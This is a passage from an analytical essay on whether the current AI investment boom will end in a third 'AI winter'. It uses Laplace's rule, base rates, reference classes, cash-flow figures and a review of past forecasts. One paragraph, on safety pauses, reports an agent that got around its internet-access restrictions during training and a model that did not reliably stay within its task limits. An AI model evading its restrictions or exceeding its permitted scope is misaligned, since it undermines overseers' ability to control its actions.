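AI has had two busts in two booms, so it must be one of the 1,650 fields in the third column, though we don't know which kind. Of those, 1,225 (74%) go on to a third bust. Laplace's rule is the same calculation with every possible chance from 0 to 100% instead of these five, and it gives exactly 3/4.

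The table also shows that two cases rule out little. Of the 1,650 fields, 350 are of kinds where a boom ends in a bust half the time or less. In Laplace's version, after two busts in two booms, the probability that the true chance of a bust is below *x* is *x*³. Cubing 0.37 gives about 5%, and cubing 0.983 gives about 95%, so there is a 90% probability that the true chance lies between about 0.37 and 0.98. Even a forecaster who trusts the rule completely can't say whether AI booms end badly a bit more than a third of the time or almost always.

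The rule assumes that every probability of a bust from 0 to 1 was equally likely before anyone looked at the history. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary booms to the record, one with a bust and one without, so two of the four booms behind the figure of 3/4 are imaginary. Some statisticians prefer to add half a boom of each kind where Laplace adds one, which gives 2.5/3, or 83%. The choice changes the answer by eight percentage points because there are only two real booms, and it would hardly matter if there were two hundred.

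How people count the winters matters more. If Haigh is right that the 1970s brought no general winter, the decade could count as a boom that ended without a bust, or as part of one long boom that lasted until 1987. Someone else might add machine translation, which did lose its American funding, as a third boom and bust.

| How someone counts | Chance of a bust | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two booms, one bust | 1/2 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
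| One long boom, one bust | 2/3 | 0.22 to 0.97 |
| Two booms, two busts | 3/4 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Three booms, three busts | 4/5 | 0.47 to 0.99 |

Reclassifying a single decade lowers the estimate from 3/4 to 1/2, which is what the rule gives for a field with no history. The interval is only slightly narrower than it would be for such a field. Someone who wanted a high figure could add Wikipedia's nine smaller episodes, and eleven busts in eleven booms would give 12/13, or 92%.

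### When would it come?

"Every boom ends" is a safe prediction because it has no date. Nothing grows fast forever, so a person who says it in 2016 and again in 2026 can't be wrong either time. The rule of succession doesn't give a date either. A 75% chance of a bust is equally compatible with a bust next spring and one in 2060, which would require very different plans.

The simplest way to include time in the calculation is to count how often winters have begun. AI got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years before 2026. Two winters began in that time, so the average rate was 2/70, or about 0.029 winters a year.

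Over ten years, that rate implies 0.29 onsets on average. It is tempting to read this as a 29% chance, but that can't be right in general, because the same multiplication gives 100% after 35 years and more than 100% after that. The average includes cases in which two or more winters begin in the same period, whereas the forecaster wants the chance of at least one. The formula for that is:

1 − exp(−rate × years)

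The chance that no winter begins is exp(−*x*), which means 2.718 raised to the power −*x*. Over ten years, exp(−0.29) is about 0.75, so the chance that at least one winter begins is about 25%. Over thirty years, that chance is 58%.

Again, the answer depends on what goes into the count:

| Onsets counted | Years counted | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | All 70 | 13% | 35% |
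| Two | All 70 | 25% | 58% |
| Three | All 70 | 35% | 72% |
| One | 45 boom years | 20% | 49% |
| Two | 39 boom years | 40% | 79% |

The last two rows leave out the years when there was no boom. That seems fairer for a forecast made in the middle of a boom, since on the standard dates a winter could hardly have begun in 1977 or 1995. Those dates give booms from 1956 to 1974, from 1980 to 1987 and from 2012 to the present, for a total of 18 + 7 + 14 = 39 years. If the 1970s winter isn't counted, the first boom runs to 1987 and the total is 45 years.

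Fourteen of those years belong to the present boom, and they are evidence too. Laplace's rule leaves them out because it counts only finished booms. Leaving them out of this estimate as well would give two onsets in 25 years and raise the ten-year chance of another onset from 40% to 55%.

All these figures assume a constant rate, so that a boom is as likely to collapse in its first year as in its fourteenth. People who think bubbles become more fragile as they grow will find this implausible, and so will people who think a technology that has lasted fourteen years has probably found real customers. We can't tell from the record whether either group is right, because the first boom lasted 18 years, the second lasted 7, and the present one is already between the two.

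The rate is also very uncertain. A standard 90% interval for a rate estimated from two events runs from about 0.36 to 6.3 events in the same period. For two winters in 70 years, that means a 5% to 59% chance of another beginning within the next decade, even if everyone agrees on the dates and that the rate is constant.

The two-onset figures of 25% and 58% are close to the 30% and 62% in the 2022 survey of language researchers, but the resemblance means almost nothing because the survey figures are percentages of respondents.

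### Booms that nobody remembers

The arithmetic so far is based on an unexamined list of past booms, but people remember booms because they burst. They rarely name a period in which a technology sold fairly well, growth slowed and the engineers moved on to something else, so a list compiled from memory probably includes too few of these periods.

Historians of AI winters are likely to see too many failures, but business historians have the opposite problem. Raff and Scranton (2017) point out in *Learning from History* that a company's long-run records tend to survive either because the company did or because it was successful enough for someone to preserve its papers. Historians of startups are therefore likely to see too many successes.

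Haigh mentions some of the missing cases in his Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s. While AI researchers were promising too much, people also made over-optimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and scientific computation, and those fields eventually exceeded the predictions. Simon's 1960 forecast of machines that could do any job in an organisation is famous partly because it failed. If relational databases are added to the sample as a third boom, one without a bust, Laplace's rule gives a 3/5 chance that the next boom ends in a bust. Three more such cases lower it to 3/8.

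Selection can also hide failures. Haigh's chart of phrases in English-language books shows that mentions of cybernetics and automata, two subjects closely related to early AI, fell sharply in the 1970s while mentions of AI rose. Falling mentions don't necessarily mean falling budgets, but they show how a subject can drop out of this kind of history. A field that fades for good has no second boom, so nobody writes about its cycles. AI serves as an example of boom and bust because it recovered, twice on the standard count. Including fields that never recovered would push the estimate back up, though by how much is unclear.

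Raff and Scranton suggest that historians start from the problems that firms faced and work forward to the outcomes, rather than backward from them. A forecaster could similarly choose booms by how they began. She might list every computing technology whose funding tripled within five years, and only then look up how each one ended. That would be a lot of work, and she would still have to decide what counts as a technology, but the endings would not affect which booms she included.

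### Two cases or one?

The rule of succession also assumes that each boom is independent of the others, like throws of a die. AI's booms had too much in common to meet that assumption. DARPA was the most important American sponsor before both busts, and many of the same people and laboratories were involved in both booms.

The programme of the main international AI conference in 1977 shows how small the leading group was. Haigh, drawing on Pamela McCorduck's early history of the field, reports that there were nine invited papers. Simon and two of his former students, one of whom was Feigenbaum, gave three. Minsky and McCarthy gave one each, and Feigenbaum's former student Doug Lenat gave another. Feigenbaum pioneered expert systems, so the second boom came partly from people the leaders of the first had trained.

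If this group was unusually prone to overpromising, or if DARPA was unusually prone to changing its mind, that one habit may have caused both busts. The couple with the unfinished kitchen would have the same problem if two of their builder's late jobs had been waiting for the same delayed tile delivery. They would learn something about the tile supplier, but less about the builder than they normally would from two late jobs.

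If the two busts were so closely linked that they counted as one case, the rule would give 2/3, not much below 3/4, but the bottom of the interval would fall from 0.37 to 0.22. The evidence probably amounts to more than one case but less than two.

### Are booms interchangeable?

Laplace's formula treats all booms alike. Statisticians call cases *exchangeable* when their order makes no difference to what anyone should expect. Throws of a die are exchangeable, but a child's scores on successive spelling tests usually are not, because the child is learning.

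According to *Learning and Projectibility*, an essay on when we can project past results into the future, a person can treat experimental results as exchangeable only if she is persuaded that the environment is stationary, meaning that whatever produces the results stays the same. Scientists build laboratories largely to keep conditions constant. But the conditions of AI funding changed between 1956 and 2026, including the sponsors, customers and machines.

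Political scientists have had a similar argument about their own field. Carpenter (2023), in *Just How Much of History Is Countable*, describes critics who think that many statistical studies of history are misconceived: "Votes, wars, protests, and petitions do not statistical samples make." The critics think the problem is worse when researchers assume that events from different periods are similar enough to go into a single sample. Counting AI busts relies on the same assumption and uses far fewer events than any of those studies.

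We can still learn from past busts despite their differences. No two kitchens are the same either, and a person who learned only from identical cases would never learn anything. But because the busts differ, the figure of 3/4 is only as good as the comparison behind it, which arithmetic can't improve.

### Why small samples persuade people

Most AI researchers know some statistics, but psychologists have found that such training helps people judge small samples less than it should. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1971) asked researchers at two professional meetings to consider an experiment on 20 people that had given a statistically significant result. If the experimenter now tests 10 more people, how likely is it that the second group, taken alone, will also give a significant result?

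The typical answer was 85%, and only 9 of the 84 people who answered gave a figure between 40% and 60%. A much more reasonable answer is about 48%. If the real effect is exactly as large as the first group suggested, a group half the size should come out very close to the threshold for significance, so it has a roughly even chance of passing.

The law of large numbers is a theorem that a large enough sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. Tversky and Kahneman joked that people also believe in a law of small numbers, expecting small samples to resemble the population just as closely. This belief could mislead people about AI. Suppose booms in a field end in busts only half the time. A field that has had two booms would still have a one-in-four chance that both ended in busts, and someone who looked at that record could easily conclude that busts were inevitable.

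Benjamin, Moore and Rabin tested the belief in two later incentivized experiments. They treat the gambler's fallacy as a form of the same bias. After several heads in a row, people with this bias think tails is due, because they expect even a short sequence to look like a fair mixture. Thinking that another AI winter is due may be the same mistake. The present boom has already lasted twice as long as the expert-system boom, but that makes a bust more likely only if booms weaken with age.

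Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that researchers rarely attribute a surprising result to chance, because they can nearly always think of a cause for it. The winter story includes many causes, most of them real, which makes it easy to forget that slightly different decisions might have led to only one bust, or none.

### Learning from one event

People can learn from a rare event in other ways than by counting how often it has happened. Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira (2009), in *Experiencing the Improbable*, distinguish two views of rare events in research on organisations. One treats a rare event as a probability, usually calculated from how often it has happened, and the other as an opportunity to work out what something unique means. Laplace remarked that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident of the next sunrise than his rule, which only counts past sunrises,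 allowed.

The best-known case for the second view is *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), in which March, Sproull and Tamuz discuss two ways organisations can learn when they have very little experience. They can examine an event in much more detail, or simulate experience they never had. Aviation relies on both because accidents are rare. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) borrows the idea and advises the industry to treat unique events as detailed stories instead of single data points.

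The bust after 1987 provides far more than one observation, because hundreds of companies had to decide whether to keep an expert system. DEC kept its systems going, while others dropped theirs. Comparing the two groups could show whether maintenance costs were the problem, regardless of how many winters there have been.

Simulating experience can mean asking what would have happened if one thing had been different. If Sun and Apollo had never sold cheap workstations, Symbolics might have lasted several more years, but its customers would still have had thousands of rules to keep up to date. If Jack Schwartz had not taken over DARPA's computing office, some of the AI contracts might have continued, though the agency would still have had less money. These are guesses, but they help separate disappointment with AI from the other causes of the collapse.

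Near misses are another source of simulated experience. The 1970s could be one, if Haigh is right that AI as a whole kept growing despite the cuts. A pessimist could take this as a warning of how close the field came to a general winter, and an optimist as evidence that a field spread over many universities can survive the loss of a few big grants. March and colleagues saw the same ambiguity in aviation, where a narrowly avoided collision is evidence of both danger and safety.

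People also tend to give near misses too little attention. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. That may be true of AI. Many writers have explained why funding collapsed after 1987, but hardly anyone has asked why the cuts of the 1970s didn't spread.

March and colleagues say that the practices they observed do not guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement. They also note that agreeing on an interpretation can conflict with getting it right. "Researchers promised too much and the money stopped" is easy to agree on, but it leaves out the federal budget cuts and the cheap workstations. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a later article in the same line of research, concludes that effective learning from rare events is rare, and that what people already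 believe matters most. A researcher who is convinced that hype causes winters will look for hype in the 1980s and find plenty, but finding it doesn't tell her whether it caused the bust.

A detailed history can therefore tell a forecaster what to look for in the present, such as customers who can't maintain what they have bought, or a field that depends on one sponsor, but it can't give her a percentage. Counting past winters can, though only a very rough one. Even with a single winter in 70 years, the estimated chance that another begins within a decade is about 13%, and most people would take precautions against a smaller risk than that. Someone who says that a bust is certain, or that it will come by 2030, needs evidence beyond the count. One more case wouldn't change the estimates much. If the present boom ends in a bust, Laplace's rule will give a 4/5 chance that the following boom does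 too, up from 3/4 for the present one. If it doesn't, the rule will give 3/5.

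## Which past cases does the present boom resemble?

The present boom is about AI, as some earlier booms were, but its finances look more like those of the railway and dot-com booms. These past booms ended differently, so a forecast depends heavily on which one the forecaster uses for comparison.

### One boom, many classes

Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it arises because we can classify a single event in many ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

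The couple with the unfinished kitchen could easily run into this problem. Their builder's record gives a 70% chance that the kitchen will be late. But suppose they live in a flat and have ordered a stone worktop, and that only 10% of kitchens in the town's flats are late, compared with 50% of kitchens with stone worktops. All three figures are correct, and their kitchen belongs to all three classes. They could look for kitchens that match theirs in every respect, but they would find only their own, which isn't finished.

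Hájek argues that part of the problem goes away once we accept that a probability is always relative to something. "The chance of a late kitchen is 70%" is incomplete until we add a condition, such as "given that this builder is fitting it." But he concedes that this doesn't tell the couple which figure to act on.

The present boom belongs to at least four classes:

| Class | Earlier members | How they ended |
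|---|---|---|
| AI booms | The 1960s, expert systems | Two busts on the standard count, one on Haigh's |
| Infrastructure investment booms | Railways, fibre-optic cable | Investment collapsed, but people kept using what was built |
| General-purpose technologies, which many industries can build on | Electricity, the personal computer, the internet | Use grew for decades, though many companies failed along the way |
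| Recent digital services | Cloud computing, social media | Use grew without a general bust |

A forecaster with enough past cases could test which way of classifying them predicts best. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check whether age or postcode better predicts claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. There have been too few technology booms to run such a test, so we have to compare the cases directly.

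### How the three periods compare

Four companies pay for most of the construction in this boom. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent an extra $1 billion over ten years, an amount these companies spend in little more than a day, even after adjusting for inflation.

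AI companies also have a lot of revenue. The figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) may be too high, because it came from unnamed sources and was far above the roughly $40 billion reported a month earlier. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gave a similar figure for OpenAI's main competitor at the end of July. Both figures are annual rates calculated from recent sales, and neither company had earned that much in a year.

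| | Early 1970s | Mid-1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments | Companies, investors and governments | Large technology companies, investors, lenders and customers |
| How concentrated is the funding? | Very: ARPA was by far the largest sponsor | Many corporate customers, but DARPA dominated American research | Very: four companies do most of the building |
| Revenue | Almost none | About $500 million from Lisp machines, plus software | Probably over $100 billion a year at two companies |
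| Running costs | Large shared computers, paid for by grants | Specialists to keep the rules up to date | Computing for every answer, and chips that need replacing |
| Technical progress | Impressive demonstrations that did not generalise | Slow in expert systems, steady in speech recognition and neural networks | Fast on most tests |
| Dependence on promises | High, because there was little to sell | High for startups and DARPA, lower for customers such as DEC | High, because spending assumes much larger revenue later |

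The present boom most resembles the 1970s in its small number of sponsors and the 1980s in its customers' uncertainty about what they are getting for their money. Its revenue and technical progress are unlike those of either period.

### Why this boom may be different

AI now has commercially promising technology, which Haigh says it lacked in the 1970s. ARPA paid for research that might be useful one day, while OpenAI's customers pay for a product they already use and can cancel from one month to the next.

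Customers are also buying more. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that, among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in a year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Some of this growth comes from AI laboratories that rent computers with investors' money, so it overstates demand from ordinary businesses.

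Technical progress is much easier to measure than it was in 1985. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index. GPT-4 scored about 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI (2026) puts the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. AI companies in this boom have had a better product to sell every few months, while DARPA spent years waiting for a generic expert system that never arrived.

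The sponsors can also afford to lose money. Symbolics sold Lisp machines and had little other income when that market disappeared, whereas Amazon also earns money from retail and Google from advertising. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts the combined net profit of seven large technology companies at about $142 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a record. If every AI product failed, most of these companies would still be among the most profitable in the world, though their share prices would fall.

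### Why it may end the same way

The companies' cash flow is less reassuring than those profits. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it will be in use, so a company can report a record profit in a quarter when it spent more than it took in. *Free cash flow*, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, includes the full cost immediately. According to Finance.ua, Amazon, Meta and Google had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later.

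Over the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft and these three companies spent nearly every dollar their businesses generated. The Turkish investment site hisse.net, in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, puts their capital expenditure at $496.7 billion and the cash from their operations at $498 billion. The surplus was $1.3 billion, down from $144.3 billion a year earlier. (Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion of capital expenditure in the same period, which would mean a deficit.)

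A rough calculation shows how much growth the companies are counting on. Suppose the equipment they buy lasts six years on average. The roughly $730 billion they are spending in 2026 then costs them about $122 billion for each year of use, a little less than the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. If they spend the same amount every year, their annual cost by the sixth year will include a sixth of each of six years' purchases, for a total of $730 billion, more than five times that revenue. This comparison overstates the gap in that some of the money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI. It also leaves out electricity and staff, which would widen the gap.

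The present boom most resembles the expert systems boom in its customers' returns. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, although many more were expanding their use of agents. Some of the other 63% may still be getting value for their money, since a company can save time without being able to find the saving in its accounts, and the 37% may be gaining more than before. But many buyers of expert systems also had working programs that saved them little.

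Funding is concentrated too. Amazon accounts for about 30% of the four companies' planned spending, so one board of directors could withdraw more money than most countries spend on research. As with ARPA, the board might cut spending for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as a bad year in retail.

People still exaggerate about AI. In a February 2025 column, quoted in the forum post *Criticism of AI hypes*, Haigh wrote that ChatGPT "took AI hype to a new level". More recently, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the system scored 99.9% with supporting software that used features OpenAI had designed, but 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare companies.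 OpenAI's claim wasn't false, but it relied on the more flattering score. Even the lower score was very rapid progress, since no leading system had reached 1% in March, and Herbert Simon had no comparable results to support his promises.

The evidence that the present boom differs from past cases is mostly about the technology and its users, while the evidence that it resembles them is mostly about whether investors will get their money back. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as "hot" and spending on it as "monstrous", and both descriptions are fair. A technology can work well, attract millions of customers and still be a bad investment at the price people paid.

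### Crashes, stalls and pauses

Besides a stall, people could mistake two other events for a bust:

- In a *market crash*, share prices fall sharply. Companies may or may not cut their spending afterwards.
- In a *safety pause*, a company stops training or releasing a system because it isn't confident that it can control it.

At the end of October 2026, the technology companies had a market scare but not a bust. Their combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion after they published their quarterly results, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 13%. Yet the four companies' spending plans for the year hardly changed, from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October, according to Fitzgerald. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The companies had little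 time to change their plans with two months of the year left, so the plans for 2027 will be a better test.

Safety pauses are new. OpenAI (2026) says in *Path to Astra* that it stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, one of its agents got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The company also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several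 weeks.

A long pause and a stall have nearly opposite causes, though they would look the same on a chart of new releases. The researchers on the 1984 panel worried that customers would find AI systems could do too little, whereas OpenAI stopped because its systems had done things the company had not authorised.

A pause could still turn into a bust. If a laboratory released nothing for a year, it would still have to pay for its computers, and its investors might not wait. A forecaster should therefore decide in advance what will count as a winter. The 2022 survey's standard was a halving of funding and jobs. By that standard, two weeks without training is not a winter, but a pause that halved both would be, even though the technology was more capable than ever.

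### Railways and the dot-com crash

Railways are the classic case of a bust in a technology that worked. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill were among the many people who bought railway shares during a bubble in nineteenth-century Britain. The shares crashed, but the companies used the money they had raised to lay track across the country, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024).

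American railway companies relied more on debt. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) says they borrowed heavily to build new lines, until they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Many of the companies went bankrupt, one of New York's largest banks failed with them, and the financial panic of 1873 followed. Canals fared worse, because railways replaced them. EconoFact suggests that a better kind of AI could similarly replace today's language models.

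The dot-com boom ended in 2000 with a stock market crash and the failure of 135 large internet companies. Investment collapsed and people lost their jobs, but internet use kept growing every year. The fibre-optic cable that telecommunications firms had spent billions on became part of the network that later companies relied on. The crash was not a sign that online shopping had failed.

The present boom began with sounder finances than the American railways, because its main sponsors could pay for construction from their profits. They are now borrowing more. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest builders' capital spending could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they generate. If that happens, the boom will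 depend on lenders' confidence, as the railways did in 1873.

If the AI boom ended in a crash in 2028, the next generation of companies would find less useful equipment to buy cheaply than the dot-com crash left. Railway track and fiber-optic cable stay useful for decades, so whoever bought a bankrupt railway could still run trains on it. Chips become outdated in a few years, though the buildings and power connections will last longer.

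Investors could also lose money in what EconoFact calls a "profitability bust", in which a technology brings real economic gains but the companies that built it cannot capture enough of them. Google already has a small version of this problem. Its managers have admitted that AI answers do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, Finance.ua reports. Users who get better answers still benefit, even if Google earns less from them. Competition could have the same effect by forcing down AI prices until no company made much profit. The standard accounts of an AI winter do not describe this outcome.

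Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, quotes Bill Briggs, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Deloitte, who did not expect a repeat of the dot-com bust because AI was still changing businesses and new business models were only starting. But the internet was also still changing businesses in 2000, and its most successful business models were yet to come. Briggs's argument is a good reason to expect the technology to last, but it gives little reason to expect share prices to hold up.

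### How often do technologies follow the hype cycle?

The *hype cycle*, a curve published by the research firm Gartner, is a popular way to combine these stories. Expectations of a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people learn what it is good for. Every year Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve. If the curve is right, a bust is coming and a recovery will follow, which should reassure both sides a little.

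The curve fits railways and the internet, but few other technologies seem to follow it. The Economist traced technologies through Gartner's data, extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany, and found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement to disappointment to wide use. About six in ten of those that reached the disappointment stage never recovered. Cloud computing and solar power spread with no obvious bust, while home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes attracted a lot of excitement, then disappointed and have not recovered.

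These two figures give a rough estimate of how often disappointment comes. Out of 100 technologies, 20 complete the cycle. If those 20 are the 40% that recover from the trough, then 50 entered it. The other 50 either spread without serious disappointment or faded without much excitement. So a technology on Gartner's list has about an even chance of a trough, well below the 75% that Laplace's rule gives for a third AI bust.

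All of these numbers are uncertain. Gartner's analysts decide where each technology belongs by judging mood rather than money. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also looked for the cycle in Gartner's data and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. The list also contains only technologies that somebody at Gartner found exciting.

AI's recent history shows that investment can grow even when enthusiasm seems to be fading. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Gartner placed generative AI, which produces text and images, past the peak of its hype curve and on the way down. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four big builders spent about $250 billion that year, and they are on course to spend nearly three times as much in 2026. Many customers may have been disappointed in 2024, but the curve gave little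 indication of where investment was heading.

### Using comparisons more carefully

People who predict a bust from past AI winters often say they are taking the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks the term has become too vague to be useful. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things he has heard people describe that way, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. He objects that calling these other methods the outside view gives them a good reputation that forecasters earned with real reference classes.

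After a comment from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo added that people sometimes pass off an analogy as a reference class. An analogy can rest on one or two loosely similar cases, while a reference class should have many cases that closely match the current one. By that standard, the record of AI winters is an analogy, since two past busts are too few to form a reference class. A reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term, and that it would be enough to ask people what they mean by it.

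The method's reputation comes from cases like one Daniel Kahneman described. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, which its members expected to take between 18 and 30 months. He asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, and their own project ended up taking eight.

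Analogies can be useful if people choose them carefully. The usual mistake is to find one that supports a forecast and stop looking. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, it relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

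Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a way to prevent this mistake. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists the possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible.
4. Each expert notes how every case resembles the situation and differs from it, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and says which outcome the case points to.
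5. The administrator takes the outcome of the highest-rated case as that expert's forecast.

The administrator uses a rule to make the final forecast because the experts may ignore their own analogies. In 22 cases in the experiment, experts made predictions that contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, compared with 45% when the administrator's rule produced the forecast.

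Green and Armstrong used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. They disguised the details and threw out answers from anyone who recognised a case.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

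In the working paper, Green and Armstrong (2004) report that experts' forecasts were 49% accurate when the analogy came from their own life or that of someone close to them, and 37% accurate when it came from a third party's account, such as a book or news report. If this holds for AI, researchers who know the expert-system crash only from a textbook should forecast less accurately from it than people who worked at Symbolics.

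The result isn't conclusive. Each group had only about 50 forecasts, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if experience made no difference. The experts also were not assigned to methods at random, and those willing to do the longer task may have been more careful people. No one knows whether a method that works for pay disputes also works for technology booms.

Still, anyone can try it on AI. Suppose the question is whether yearly investment in AI will fall by at least half before 2032 and stay low for three years, and whether use of AI will fall as well. Someone working from the comparison of the three periods might rate past cases like this:

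| Past case | Main similarity | Main difference | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the 1970s | Very few sponsors | It had almost nothing to sell | 2 | No general bust, on Haigh's evidence |
| Expert systems | Customers unsure of their returns | Revenue was tiny and the product hardly improved | 4 | Investment and use both fell |
| American railways | Companies borrow to build ahead of demand | Track lasts much longer than chips | 6 | Investment fell, use grew |
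| Dot-com boom | Private money, real users, fast improvement | Today's main sponsors are very profitable | 7 | Investment fell, use grew |
| Cloud computing | Some of the same companies, building the same kind of data centre | Spending was much smaller compared with income | 6 | No bust |

The dot-com boom has the highest rating, so the forecast is that investment will fall while use continues to grow. That forecast is fragile, because someone who gave more weight to the sponsors' profits might rate cloud computing an 8 and so predict no bust. But to predict a repeat of the second AI winter, with investment and use falling together, they would have to raise the rating for expert systems from 4 to 8, despite the differences in revenue and technical progress.

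These comparisons need better judges than one person working from a table. The working paper suggests that long experience in a field matters less than having several relevant cases to draw on and knowing the closest one firsthand. The best person to ask about an AI bust may therefore be someone who laid fibre-optic cable in 1999 and later built data centres for a cloud company, even if she knows little about the history of AI.

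## How have forecasts of a new AI winter fared?

Forecasts of a new AI winter have fared badly so far, at least those that named a date. People have predicted one in most years since 2016, and no lasting, field-wide fall in funding has followed. But few of them named a date, so many could still claim to have been right if a bust came in 2027.

### Ten years of warnings

In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argued that most companies had little use for the new methods. In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was running into its limits.

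According to Mind Matters' *AI Winter Is Coming* (2018), a promising wave of AI had crashed roughly every decade since the late 1960s. That would make about five crashes, compared with two in the standard history. Thomas Nield, posting as thomasnield (2018) in a programmers' chat group, was one of the few forecasters to give a deadline. He expected a winter in "2-5 years" and linked to a critique of deep learning.

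Sebastian Schuchmann published *Probability of an Approaching AI Winter* in August 2019. *AI and Its New Winter*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2020), cites it and two other articles for talk of "another predictable winter". A reference chapter from Salem Press also discusses Schuchmann's article, and reports that prominent researchers thought a new winter was beginning. Schuchmann's article shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction, because discussing how probable a winter is doesn't mean expecting one.

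Peter McCluskey gave odds for another AI winter in *Another AI Winter?* (2019), on his blog Bayesian Investor. AI Futures' *AI Winter Is Coming?* (2021) based its warning on the field's history. In 2023, William Eden argued on Twitter that a winter was coming, and Erich Grunewald replied with a definition and a probability in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*.

The recent warnings are mostly about money. *First sign of GenAI Winter?* (Gary Marcus, 2024) pointed to a drop in seed funding, the first money that startups raise. *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype* (Tania Duarte, 2024) pointed to slow adoption and falling share prices. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (2025), Remmelt offered to bet on a crash, and a month later he found someone to take the bet (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*). An ITOps Times article from the same year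 gave a conditional warning on technical grounds.

Scoring these forecasts fairly takes a few rules:

- A forecast without a date can't fail, though it becomes less useful with every year that passes.
- A forecast with a date stays open until then, unless events settle it sooner.
- Lower share prices don't count as a winter, and neither does a dip in one kind of investment.
- A conditional forecast can fail only if its condition comes true.

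| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Main grounds | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2016 | The boom "must soon bust" if it rests on hopes of remaking the economy | None | Economics | No bust in ten years |
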